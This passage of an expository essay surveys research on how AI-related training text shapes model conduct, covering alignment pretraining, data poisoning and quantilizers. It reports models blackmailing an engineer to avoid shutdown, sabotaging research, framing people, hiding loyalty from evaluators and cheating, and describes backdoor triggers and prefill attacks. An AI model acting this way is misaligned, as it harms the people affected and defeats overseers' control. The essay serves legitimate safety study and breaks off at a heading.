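*Alignment Pretraining* is the first controlled test of this idea. The team trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer, better documents. The versions differed only in what their training text contained about AI.

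The first version used the text as it was. For the second, the team used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI and unflattering mentions of intelligent non-human beings such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the main corpus, which the team replaced by repeating some of the remaining text. The third and fourth versions kept all the original text and added about 1% more. The documents added to the third described AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations, while those added to the fourth described AIs behaving well in them.

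Language models wrote these documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. In those about good conduct, the AI often considered the harmful option first, and the documents explained why it rejected that option.

The team tested the results with 4,174 short scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from books, articles and podcasts about AI safety. In one, an AI designing its own successor can make it follow the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The harmful option always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The models chose between two answers after a prompt told them they were an AI assistant.

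The team had generated documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, on average about 2,800 of each kind per scenario. It generated none for the other 1,503, to check whether the effect carried over to them. The table gives the share of harmful choices before post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
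| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model with no preference would score 50%, because there were two options and the team tried them in both orders. The unfiltered model was not far from that on average, and the bad examples brought it to 50%. The bad examples had no effect on the held-out scenarios. The good examples had a very large effect on both sets.

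The filtered model is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm. It was trained on almost none of that writing, and it chose well 69% of the time on the first set and 78% on the second. This fits the optimists' belief that human text in general encourages decent conduct, while stories about machines discourage it. However, the blocklist removed technical articles as well as stories about killer robots, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the harm. Some of the preference may also come from the wording of the options, since being "genuinely aligned with the goals" of one's developers sounds better than misleading evaluators, even to someone who has never heard of AI.

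Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the team trained each version only once. The error bars account for different wordings of the prompt but not for variation between training runs. That hardly matters for a drop from 45% to 9%, but it leaves some doubt about a rise from 45% to 51%.

### What survived post-training

All four versions then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With standing instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that began with good examples made the harmful choice 9% of the time on the scenarios with matching documents, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Post-training narrowed the gap, but most of it remained.

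The model that began with bad examples ended up better than the unfiltered one, with or without those instructions. The team suggests that seeing a lot of some bad behavior early on may make a model easier to train away from it, as earlier work on toxic text had found, because the model has to represent misbehavior clearly before post-training can single it out. Whatever the explanation, counting votes can't account for this result, because extra votes for one side should never help the other. But when the team added bad examples near the end of pretraining instead of throughout, some of the harm persisted after post-training.

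Good examples also worked when they were added late. In one variant, the finished base model was trained on another billion tokens, half of them good examples. After post-training, it made the harmful choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples from the start. Both rates are higher than the 9% above, probably because this comparison left out the standing instructions. The half a billion tokens of late examples made up less than 0.1% of the variant's training data, and were about a tenth of the amount used in the other model for a similar effect.

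The good examples did cost something in general ability. Average scores on seven standard tests fell by two to four percentage points.

### A tenth of the text about AI

These figures allow a rough check of the majority thesis. The good examples made up about 1% of the tokens in the whole corpus. They were also a minority of the text about AI, at roughly a tenth, since the blocklist had removed 46.5 billion tokens and the good examples came to about 5 billion. Yet adding them cut harmful choices by four-fifths.

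The team's documents were probably a large majority of the text on each exact dilemma, since few people have written about an AI that must decide whom its successor will obey. A majority of the relevant text could therefore explain why harmful choices fell on those dilemmas. The experiment would then be a well-intentioned form of saturation, which works on narrow topics for the same reason. But this can't explain why harmful choices fell just as steeply in the held-out scenarios, for which the team wrote no documents.

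The model seems to have learned a more general lesson, roughly that an AI in a difficult situation does the right thing. If so, a text's relevance depended on the character it portrayed as well as its topic. The held-out test was fairly easy, though. Its scenarios came from the same writer, used the same format and covered similar dangers, such as deception and power-seeking, so it shows that the lesson carried over to similar cases.

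The study's obvious weakness is that the models were small and only had to pick an answer. A model that favors option A in one step may act differently after an hour of work with access to a company's email. These models could not do such work, and the team describes the results as tendencies rather than demonstrated conduct.

### Teaching Claude reasons

Anthropic's experiments on much larger models address part of that weakness. In earlier research, the company put models in fictional offices where they read email and used tools. Many behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude did this and how to stop it.

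They concluded that the main cause was a gap in post-training. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training on harmless behavior consisted of chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories. One test supports this directly. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The scenario was otherwise identical, so the difference must come from which character the model thought it was playing.

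The most obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but this helped surprisingly little. The next table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime).

| Added training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
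| The same, with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To get answers that included reasons, the team gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to work openly within established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The resulting answers discussed why the tempting act was wrong, whereas the earlier ones often just did the task without mentioning the temptation. When an assistant ignores a chance to blackmail someone, the text doesn't show whether it thought blackmail was wrong or didn't notice the chance.

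The last row is the most striking. In those conversations a user, rather than the AI, faces the temptation and asks for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around someone's oversight, and the assistant talks the problem through in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave and why. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

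Nobody could have predicted this by counting texts about blackmail, because hardly any of the advice concerned it. The conversations and the tests had the assistant's character in common. Somebody who gives careful advice about other people's dilemmas is unlikely to blackmail an engineer, and the model appears to have generalized accordingly.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried documents that resemble pretraining text. They trained base models on discussions of the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, then gave them a short course of ordinary chat training. With a large, well-made set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many just showed an AI handling a difficult conversation. When the team rewrote documents as questions and answers in a chat, the model learned their content less well.

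Such documents can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used a related method. Before any alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave. Two models that had seen different specifications could then develop different values from identical alignment training.

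### Putting harmful text in context

One approach is to add a small set of well-chosen documents, and another is to rewrite the harmful ones. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that deleting harmful text wastes what can be learned from it, and that post-training can't reliably undo what a model has learned from it.

Their classifier scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harm, and another model rewrote unsafe ones to explain the danger. For example, a bare catalogue page for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is so sad. The rewriting produced 100 billion tokens of new text. The worst pages also became dialogues in which one speaker refuses the other's harmful request and explains why, and then short educational articles with the same moral.

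In tests designed to draw harmful answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the success rate of the attempts fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Its scores on standard tests of ability held up, though it became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. The package also included a tag that marked harmful passages during training and a method of generating answers that steers away from text likely to need the tag, so the fall in the success rate is weak evidence about any one kind of text.

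The result from Maini and colleagues also isn't evidence that a small minority of text has a large effect, since 100 billion tokens is a large addition to a corpus of several hundred billion. It is more relevant to the difference between describing harm and endorsing it. In many of the refusals, Maini and colleagues replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations such as student and teacher. Their text thus teaches that people in general decline harmful requests, while the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* teach that AIs do. An assistant trained on the first kind of text might be more likely to keep refusing when a user persuades it to play someone else, but neither study compared the two.

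### Whether the character is sincere

Text about good conduct may teach a model to behave well without determining what kind of character produces that behavior. One assistant might leave a colleague's password alone because it isn't theirs to use, while another might do so because the administrator is watching. If both leave it alone 99% of the time when observed, even a thousand accounts of good behavior under observation would not change the relative odds of the two characters.

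Accounts of unobserved moments are more informative. Suppose that when nobody can find out, the honest assistant leaves the password alone 95% of the time and the other assistant does so only 40% of the time. Each account of the password being left alone then multiplies the odds in favor of honesty by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and five of them multiply the odds by about 76. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it shows why the content of an example can matter more than the number of examples.

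A narrator can describe what a character thinks when alone, which is why Kutasov and colleagues used stories. Their stories show how the AI reaches a decision and how it copes with criticism or pressure. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team isn't sure that describing the AI's thoughts is what helped. Any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

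Even the best story only describes a sincere character, so the model may learn to write about that character without taking it on. After training on the constitution, models answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product that did very well on the blackmail test.

Some writers suspect that a model's character doesn't account for all of its behavior. In one popular image, the assistant is a friendly mask on an alien creature that plays the part for reasons of its own. Marks and colleagues contrast this with a picture in which the model resembles a simulator with no aims, and any aims belong to the characters it simulates. They don't know which is nearer the truth. *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong with no experiments of its own,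 points out that the value of each alignment technique depends on the answer. If much of a model's behavior comes from something other than its character, improving the characters in its training text won't change that part.

Training by reward could make this worse. A reader's comment on the essay by Marks and colleagues refers to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers eventually use more computing power for such training than for pretraining, and the training distorts the model's earlier character. *Alignment Pretraining* did not test the kinds of reward training that leading developers now use for reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through a round of reinforcement learning, but that round rewarded harmless behavior. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

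### Situations nobody has described

An assistant might find a login that another copy of itself saved an hour earlier while working for a different user. It could treat the login as its own, like a note it had left itself, or as somebody else's, like a colleague's password. People have written plenty about both situations, but because people don't have copies, they have written little about which comparison applies, and the corpus contains no majority view on that question.

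Marks and colleagues list several traits they would like an assistant to have that seldom appear in fiction. These include comfort with being turned off or modified, the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself, and ease with having no lasting memory. A model that has only human characters to draw on may predict that the assistant will fear shutdown, since nearly every character in a novel wants to live. Ordinary human decency doesn't supply these traits, because even a thoroughly decent person would resist being switched off.

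They recommend writing the missing characters into the training text, and regard Claude's constitution partly as an attempt to do so. This works only for situations that someone has thought of. The held-out scenarios in *Alignment Pretraining* had no documents written for them, but they came from textbook material on AI safety, so people had already described those dangers in some detail. A truly new situation would be a harder test, but nobody can prepare one with much confidence.

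### How far the training carries

Anthropic's own researchers are cautious about how well any of this transfers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update came seven months after Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, whose methods the company had been using on its products since Claude Opus 4.5.

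Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations much like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A low score on one test can therefore hide a problem that remains elsewhere. *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that good examples in pretraining did not stop models from becoming broadly hostile after later training on a narrow kind of bad behavior.

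*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. In it, AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But these problems have established public tests, and reducing deception on a new test of deception is a fairly limited form of generalization. Lindsey's complaint is about a whole character, which would have to show up in situations that have no test yet.

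The relevance view predicts poor generalization, which is a problem for developers. If conduct depends on context, training in one context should mostly affect others that the model treats as similar. In those contexts, a few million tokens can outweigh the bulk of the corpus. In other contexts, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, so the balance of ordinary human text matters again.

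Developers can try to widen the range. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to their existing training dialogues about harmful requests. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. The model still improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, by a small but significant margin, apparently because it had learned that having tools doesn't make it a different character.

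## Whether training follows the majority

All four views assume that the number of texts on each side affects what a model does. Pretraining pushes a model toward the frequencies in its corpus, but the model's behavior also depends on the rule used to turn its probabilities into words. Training also treats some minority texts very differently from others.

### From a split to an answer

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to asking about a password and 40% to logging in with it. The software that runs the model has to pick one, a step called decoding. Plain sampling picks each option as often as its probability suggests. A setting called the temperature, T, can make the likelier options likelier still. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

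qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A sampling temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. T = 0.5 squares them and rescales them to sum to 1, so the probability of asking rises from 60% to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches 100%. Always choosing that option is called greedy decoding.

| Probability of asking | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
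|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Condorcet's argument requires selecting the majority answer, and sampling at a low temperature can do this. *Transcendence* (2024) describes low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts whose work a model has learned from. It proves that the model can outperform all of them this way, provided that its most likely answers are better than the best expert's. The bottom row of the table shows that when most of the experts are wrong, a sound minority of 40% disappears completely.

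Decoding also works one token at a time, so safe replies can split the vote and lose even if they differ only in wording. For example, the 60% that favors asking might be split evenly between replies that begin "I", "Before" and "Could", while the 40% that favors logging in always begins "Logging". Each safe first word then has only 20%, so under greedy decoding the model logs in. At T = 0.5, it logs in 57% of the time.

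### One percent of a million

A model that reproduces a 99% majority for safe behavior still acts unsafely in 10,000 of every million conversations. Whether a lower temperature helps depends on how those failures are distributed. If every conversation carries a 1% chance of unsafe behavior, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the expected number of failures from 10,000 to about 100. But if the model is always safe in 99% of conversations and always unsafe in the rest, because the unsafe answer is the most likely one there, lowering the temperature prevents none of the 10,000 failures.

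Greedy decoding can also make a model look safer in tests than it is in use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. They took one greedy answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers at T = 1. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

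| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged about three million answers from each model tested, so some of the rarest cases may be the judge's mistakes. The models tested were also small. Still, safety training had clearly made many harmful answers rare without removing them.

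Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from the altered version and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

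Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce a given bad behavior, then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add requests. The growth was regular enough for them to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

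### Scattered errors and coherent errors

Decoding calculations start from the model's probabilities. Whether those probabilities match the corpus has to be tested, which is easiest when researchers control every document and know every right answer.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one corpus the errors were random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11. In another they were coherent, with one false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

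Krestnikov compared the probability of the right answer with the total probability of all the wrong answers that the program generating the errors could have produced. On this measure, 50% means no preference. Comparing the right answer with only one wrong answer is misleading when errors are scattered. If the wrong answer to a problem can take ten forms, a model that has only learned the frequencies gives 50% to the right answer and 5% to each wrong one. The right answer is then more probable than any single wrong one, even though the model has no preference for it.

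| Parameters | Right answer's share, scattered errors | Right answer's share, coherent error | Pairs won by the right answer, scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

The model with 86 million parameters assigned the right answer 59.0% of the probability when the competing errors were scattered and 48.8% when they were coherent. The figures for coherent errors are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text is more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the figure for the largest model was 49.3%. The figures for scattered errors are low in smaller models partly because of a flaw in the measure, since those models spread probability over wrong answers that were absent from their training data.

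Training modestly discounted the scattered errors but did not discount the coherent one. This may be because correct solutions share rules that help predict other solutions, while a scattered error doesn't help predict anything else. A coherent false rule helps prediction as much as a true one if half the texts follow it.

The difference is larger when the model has to produce an answer. With greedy decoding, the largest models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with scattered errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. When probability is spread over many different wrong answers, the right answer can be the most likely one even with less than half of the total.

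Krestnikov also varied the frequencies. When there were four scattered errors for each correct solution, the correct answer made up only 20% of the texts but still received 36% of the probability. The correct answer can therefore receive more than its share when the errors are scattered, but it had no such advantage when they were coherent. When coherent errors made up 60% of the corpus, the model gave the false answer a higher probability in 72% of pairs, and at 80% this rose to 90% of pairs. These are counts of pairs, not probabilities, so they don't mean that the model exaggerated the majority, since a model that matched a 60–40 split perfectly would favor the false answer in every pair. The figures also come only from the smallest model.

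In a later experiment with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the wrong answers varied, but in one corpus a digit in the problem determined which one appeared. When the models could predict the error from that digit, the right answer's share fell from about 55% to about 43%. The models may have favored the false system, or they may only have been less sure of the right answer, which they still gave more probability than the particular error it was paired with.

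### What Krestnikov withdrew

The paper's title comes from an idea that its latest version no longer treats as established. Krestnikov had argued that models favor truth because true solutions compress better, meaning that a short set of rules can reproduce them, so more complicated false systems should lose more probability. The evidence was that the right answer won 47% of pairs against one false rule and 79% against a random mixture of two. But when Krestnikov added up all the wrong answers, the right answer's share of the probability was 47.9% in the first case and 47.8% in the second. The apparent effect came from splitting the false probability between two answers.

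A second experiment, which made a single false rule increasingly complicated, failed in the same way. Krestnikov withdrew the claims that complexity has a graded effect, that coherent errors push the preference for truth below chance, and that this preference appears at every model size.

Consistency is evidently not always enough for an error to hold its share of probability. In one unexplained exception, a coherent false rule that made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the solution correct lost some probability to the truth, with the right answer at 55.6% in the largest of the small models.

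The main experiments used small models and formal mathematics, and one author did all the work. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs partly supported their results. When half the paragraphs in a corpus consistently had France replaced with Japan and Paris with Tokyo, the models showed no preference for the true version. The test could not measure scattered substitutions, because there were too many possible wrong paragraphs to add up. None of these experiments involved conduct. But Krestnikov's controls are unusually good, and they show how easily a count of wins can be mistaken for a preference for truth.

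### Random labels

Years earlier, researchers who train image classifiers had seen scattered errors cancel out. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labeled pictures of handwritten digits for each correctly labeled one. Only about 11% of the labels were then right, including those right by chance. The best network still recognized 91% of new digits.

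The reason is that the right label remained the most common one. Suppose a share η of labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. The right label then leads each wrong one as long as

1 − η > η/(K − 1), or η < (K − 1)/K

With ten digits, the limit on the share of wrong labels is 90%, and about 89% were wrong in the most extreme test. With only two classes, the limit is 50%, so wrong labels have to be a minority. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that, with enough data, certain networks do as well as possible up to the limit for their number of classes.

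When Rolnick and colleagues concentrated the errors on particular wrong labels, the networks performed well until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. Noisier data also required more correctly labeled pictures. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 of them when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

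An image classifier normally reports its most likely label, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. If its probabilities matched the labels in the most extreme test, it would assign about 11% to the right digit and about 10% to each wrong one. Sampling from those probabilities would give a wrong digit about nine times out of ten. These results are therefore much more encouraging for a system that always gives its most likely answer than for one that samples.

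### Popular falsehoods

People who are wrong about something usually share the same false belief, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. It tested models of the time, including GPT-3, with greedy decoding. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small version of GPT-3 described a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

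Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models were better at learning the text, including its falsehoods. But the questions were deliberately hard. To select more than half of them, the team tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. The 58% is therefore a poor measure of how often a model repeated falsehoods in ordinary use.

The trend with size has not held up as a general rule. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested still larger models on eleven other tasks where larger models had seemed to do worse. Performance recovered on six of the tasks and kept getting worse on four. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 base models from 16 families on TruthfulQA itself. In most families, scores fell with size among the smaller models, then rose with size among the larger ones. In the best-studied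 family, scores began to rise at about 3.5 billion parameters, with a wide margin of error. Families trained on carefully selected text showed no fall.

Amin is the sole author and uses their own framework, and the comparison relies on public scores. Many published TruthfulQA scores use the test's multiple-choice version. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could pick the right option in that version 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. Some of the rise in scores among larger models may therefore come from patterns in how the wrong options were written. The test's creators responded to the flaw with a new version.

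Base models can probably learn both a popular falsehood and its correction, and which one they produce depends on the context. Post-training can then favor the correction. Kalai and colleagues cite several post-training methods that reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers.

### One corpus, different behavior

If a model's behavior depended only on the balance of its training text, it should stabilize once the model has read enough of that text. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using pretraining checkpoints from two open model families. The training text was in random order, so consecutive checkpoints had seen almost exactly the same mix.

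One test gave the model arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The model could answer correctly with 8 or continue the pattern with 4. A 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of such problems right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary tests hardly changed. Models also switched back and forth between favoring what is true and favoring what only sounds true, for instance when judging the correct but surprising claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year.

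Results varied similarly when the team trained saved versions on insecure code, which can make a model hostile on unrelated subjects. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer. In another comparison, the team gave two saved versions identical post-training and then attacked them by writing the opening words of a harmful answer. One resisted 53% of the time and the other 21%.

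Wen and colleagues think that shallow habits and more general skills compete for limited space in the model, and that the most recent training text may determine which prevails. Larger models did better, but showed the same swings on harder tasks. Whatever the cause, the mix of text in a corpus cannot explain differences between models trained on the same mix.

### Small minorities in a setting of their own

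The near-constant number of planted documents mentioned in the discussion of the Pravda network comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora scaled to model size, and planted documents that taught the models a harmless malfunction, producing gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest corpus.

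A tiny minority of documents could have this effect because the phrase appeared only in them, so the rest of the training text contained no competing examples of what follows it. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally. In further experiments, training on more clean text gradually weakened the effect.

Adding clean text during training can also have the opposite effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from a user called Michael and all answered with obsolete names from *Birds of America*, a book of 1838. The models then adopted a 19th-century manner in at most 10% of their answers to Michael on other subjects. When the team added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern names, the share rose to more than 70%. Other users still got modern answers.

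Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples supply a contrast. If Michael makes every request, the subject of birds could also explain the odd answers. Once other people ask about birds and get ordinary answers, Michael is the only remaining explanation. They found a similar pattern with cheating. Training only on examples of cheating on a task, all under an instruction that invited it, had little effect on behavior outside the task. When the team cut these to 20% of the training examples and filled the rest with ordinary ones, misaligned answers to unrelated questions under that instruction rose from about 7% to 16%. Under a normal instruction, the rate did not change.

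The bad examples had more influence when they were a fifth of the data than when they were all of it, the reverse of what a count by share would predict. But the effect needed enough marked examples and was strongest when the clean ones were very similar to them. All the conduct results come from a short round of training on an 8-billion-parameter model.

A single correct document may have hardly any effect on a model, even if nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. Kalai and colleagues show that base models should make errors even if their corpus contains none, because they cannot infer arbitrary facts from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

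### When bad text helps

A minority of the training text can also affect how easily developers correct a model later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text and different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up as much as 25% of the total. The table compares average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100 on one test, for models trained with no 4chan posts and with 10%.

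| After pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The base model became more toxic, as a count of the training text would predict, but every correction then worked better. One correction, steering, pushes the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity. Li and colleagues found that this pattern was more distinct in models trained on more toxic text, so they could suppress it with less damage to everything else. Strong steering still made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan posts.

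The benefit from steering was greatest at a share of around 10% and shrank beyond that. The best share could be quite different in a larger model. Rude language is also easier to recognize than unsafe conduct, which can be polite. Still, the result fits the explanation that *Alignment Pretraining* gives for its own odd finding about bad examples.

### Which minorities last

Minority examples in the training text tend to have little effect on a model when they have nothing in common. If a thousand people each make a different mistake with a password, the model learns little from them about what to do next, and decoding at a low temperature removes most of their remaining influence on its output. Models also tend to lose facts that appear only once in the training text, even when those facts are true.

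A minority that follows one learnable rule seems to keep roughly its share of the probability. If a name, a phrase or a type of situation also marks where the rule applies, the model can follow the minority there while its average behavior stays the same. Scripted state news follows a consistent rule, and so does much unsafe advice. The three bloggers who favored using whatever login works shared one simple rule, while the safe alternatives included asking the user, asking the colleague and applying for access. If conduct resembles arithmetic in this respect, training would preserve a minority like these bloggers.

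That is a big assumption, because people give reasons for conduct and models learn from the reasons too. To test it directly, researchers could write several thousand documents about assistants that encounter a locked file, and give each assistant the same six possible actions. The fixed list would let them add up the probability of every unsafe action, as Krestnikov did with wrong answers. They would set the share of unsafe assistants at 1%, 10%, 40% or 60%. In some corpora, all the unsafe assistants would follow the rule that anything technically possible is allowed. In others, they would break different norms for unrelated reasons, and in a third group, they would misbehave only when working at night.

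After identical post-training, each model would face new situations with real tools, thousands of times each, at an ordinary sampling temperature. If only the share of unsafe documents affected the results, the case for counting documents would be much stronger. If post-training removed the scattered misconduct but not the misconduct that follows a rule, a developer would need to know how the unsafe texts in a corpus agree with one another, as well as how many there are. Each version would need several training runs, because Wen and colleagues found large swings within a single run. Researchers could save money by continuing the pretraining of an existing model, as the study of Chinese state media did, but training on the documents last could exaggerate their influence.

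## Whether staying close to human text keeps an AI safe

Developers also train models with rewards, which makes high-scoring actions more likely. If the score measures how quickly an assistant updates the sales report, this training favors logging in as the colleague, even if very few people in the corpus would do that. Several methods try to limit the damage by keeping the system close to what people do, using how often an action appears in human text to constrain the search for a high score. For that constraint to work, the text has to meet a much higher standard than showing safe behavior most of the time.

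### Imitation as a baseline

The strictest limit would be to imitate people and not optimize at all. A perfect imitator would do harm about as often as people do, and it wouldn't search for clever actions that nobody would consider. Some researchers doubt that a learned imitator would be this safe. People make plans, so a model that imitates them may learn to plan too, possibly toward a slightly different goal. Others reply that training on human examples might leave a model with a slightly wrong human goal, but should not leave it with superhuman scheming, which would predict those examples badly.

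Even a perfect imitator would make rare mistakes, and these would add up over many actions. Pure imitation also gives up most of the benefit of training by reward, because people can recognize and reward a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is a system that optimizes only to a limited degree. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a 2016 paper, *Quantilizers*, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrates the problem with unlimited optimization by describing a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

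A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution over actions (how often careful people would take each one), an estimate of each action's value, and a fraction q. It then follows three steps:

1. Rank the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest.
2. Go down the ranking until the actions make up a share q of the trusted distribution.
3. Pick one of those actions at random, in proportion to its trusted probability.

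In the sales report example, the estimated value might measure only how soon the report is up to date:

| Action | Estimated value | Trusted distribution | Quantilizer, q = 10% | Quantilizer, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in as the colleague | 10 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Phone the administrator for access | 9 | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| Ask the colleague to do the update | 8 | 15% | 50% | 0% |
| Ask the user what to do | 6 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
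| File a request and wait | 3 | 30% | 0% | 0% |

At q = 10%, the first two actions fill half of the quota, and part of the third fills the rest. An ordinary maximizer would take the highest-valued action available, even one that nobody has ever taken, such as rewriting the permission system. A quantilizer never takes an action with zero probability in the trusted distribution. But at q = 1% it always logs in as the colleague, which 99% of careful workers wouldn't do.

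### What the quantilizer guarantees

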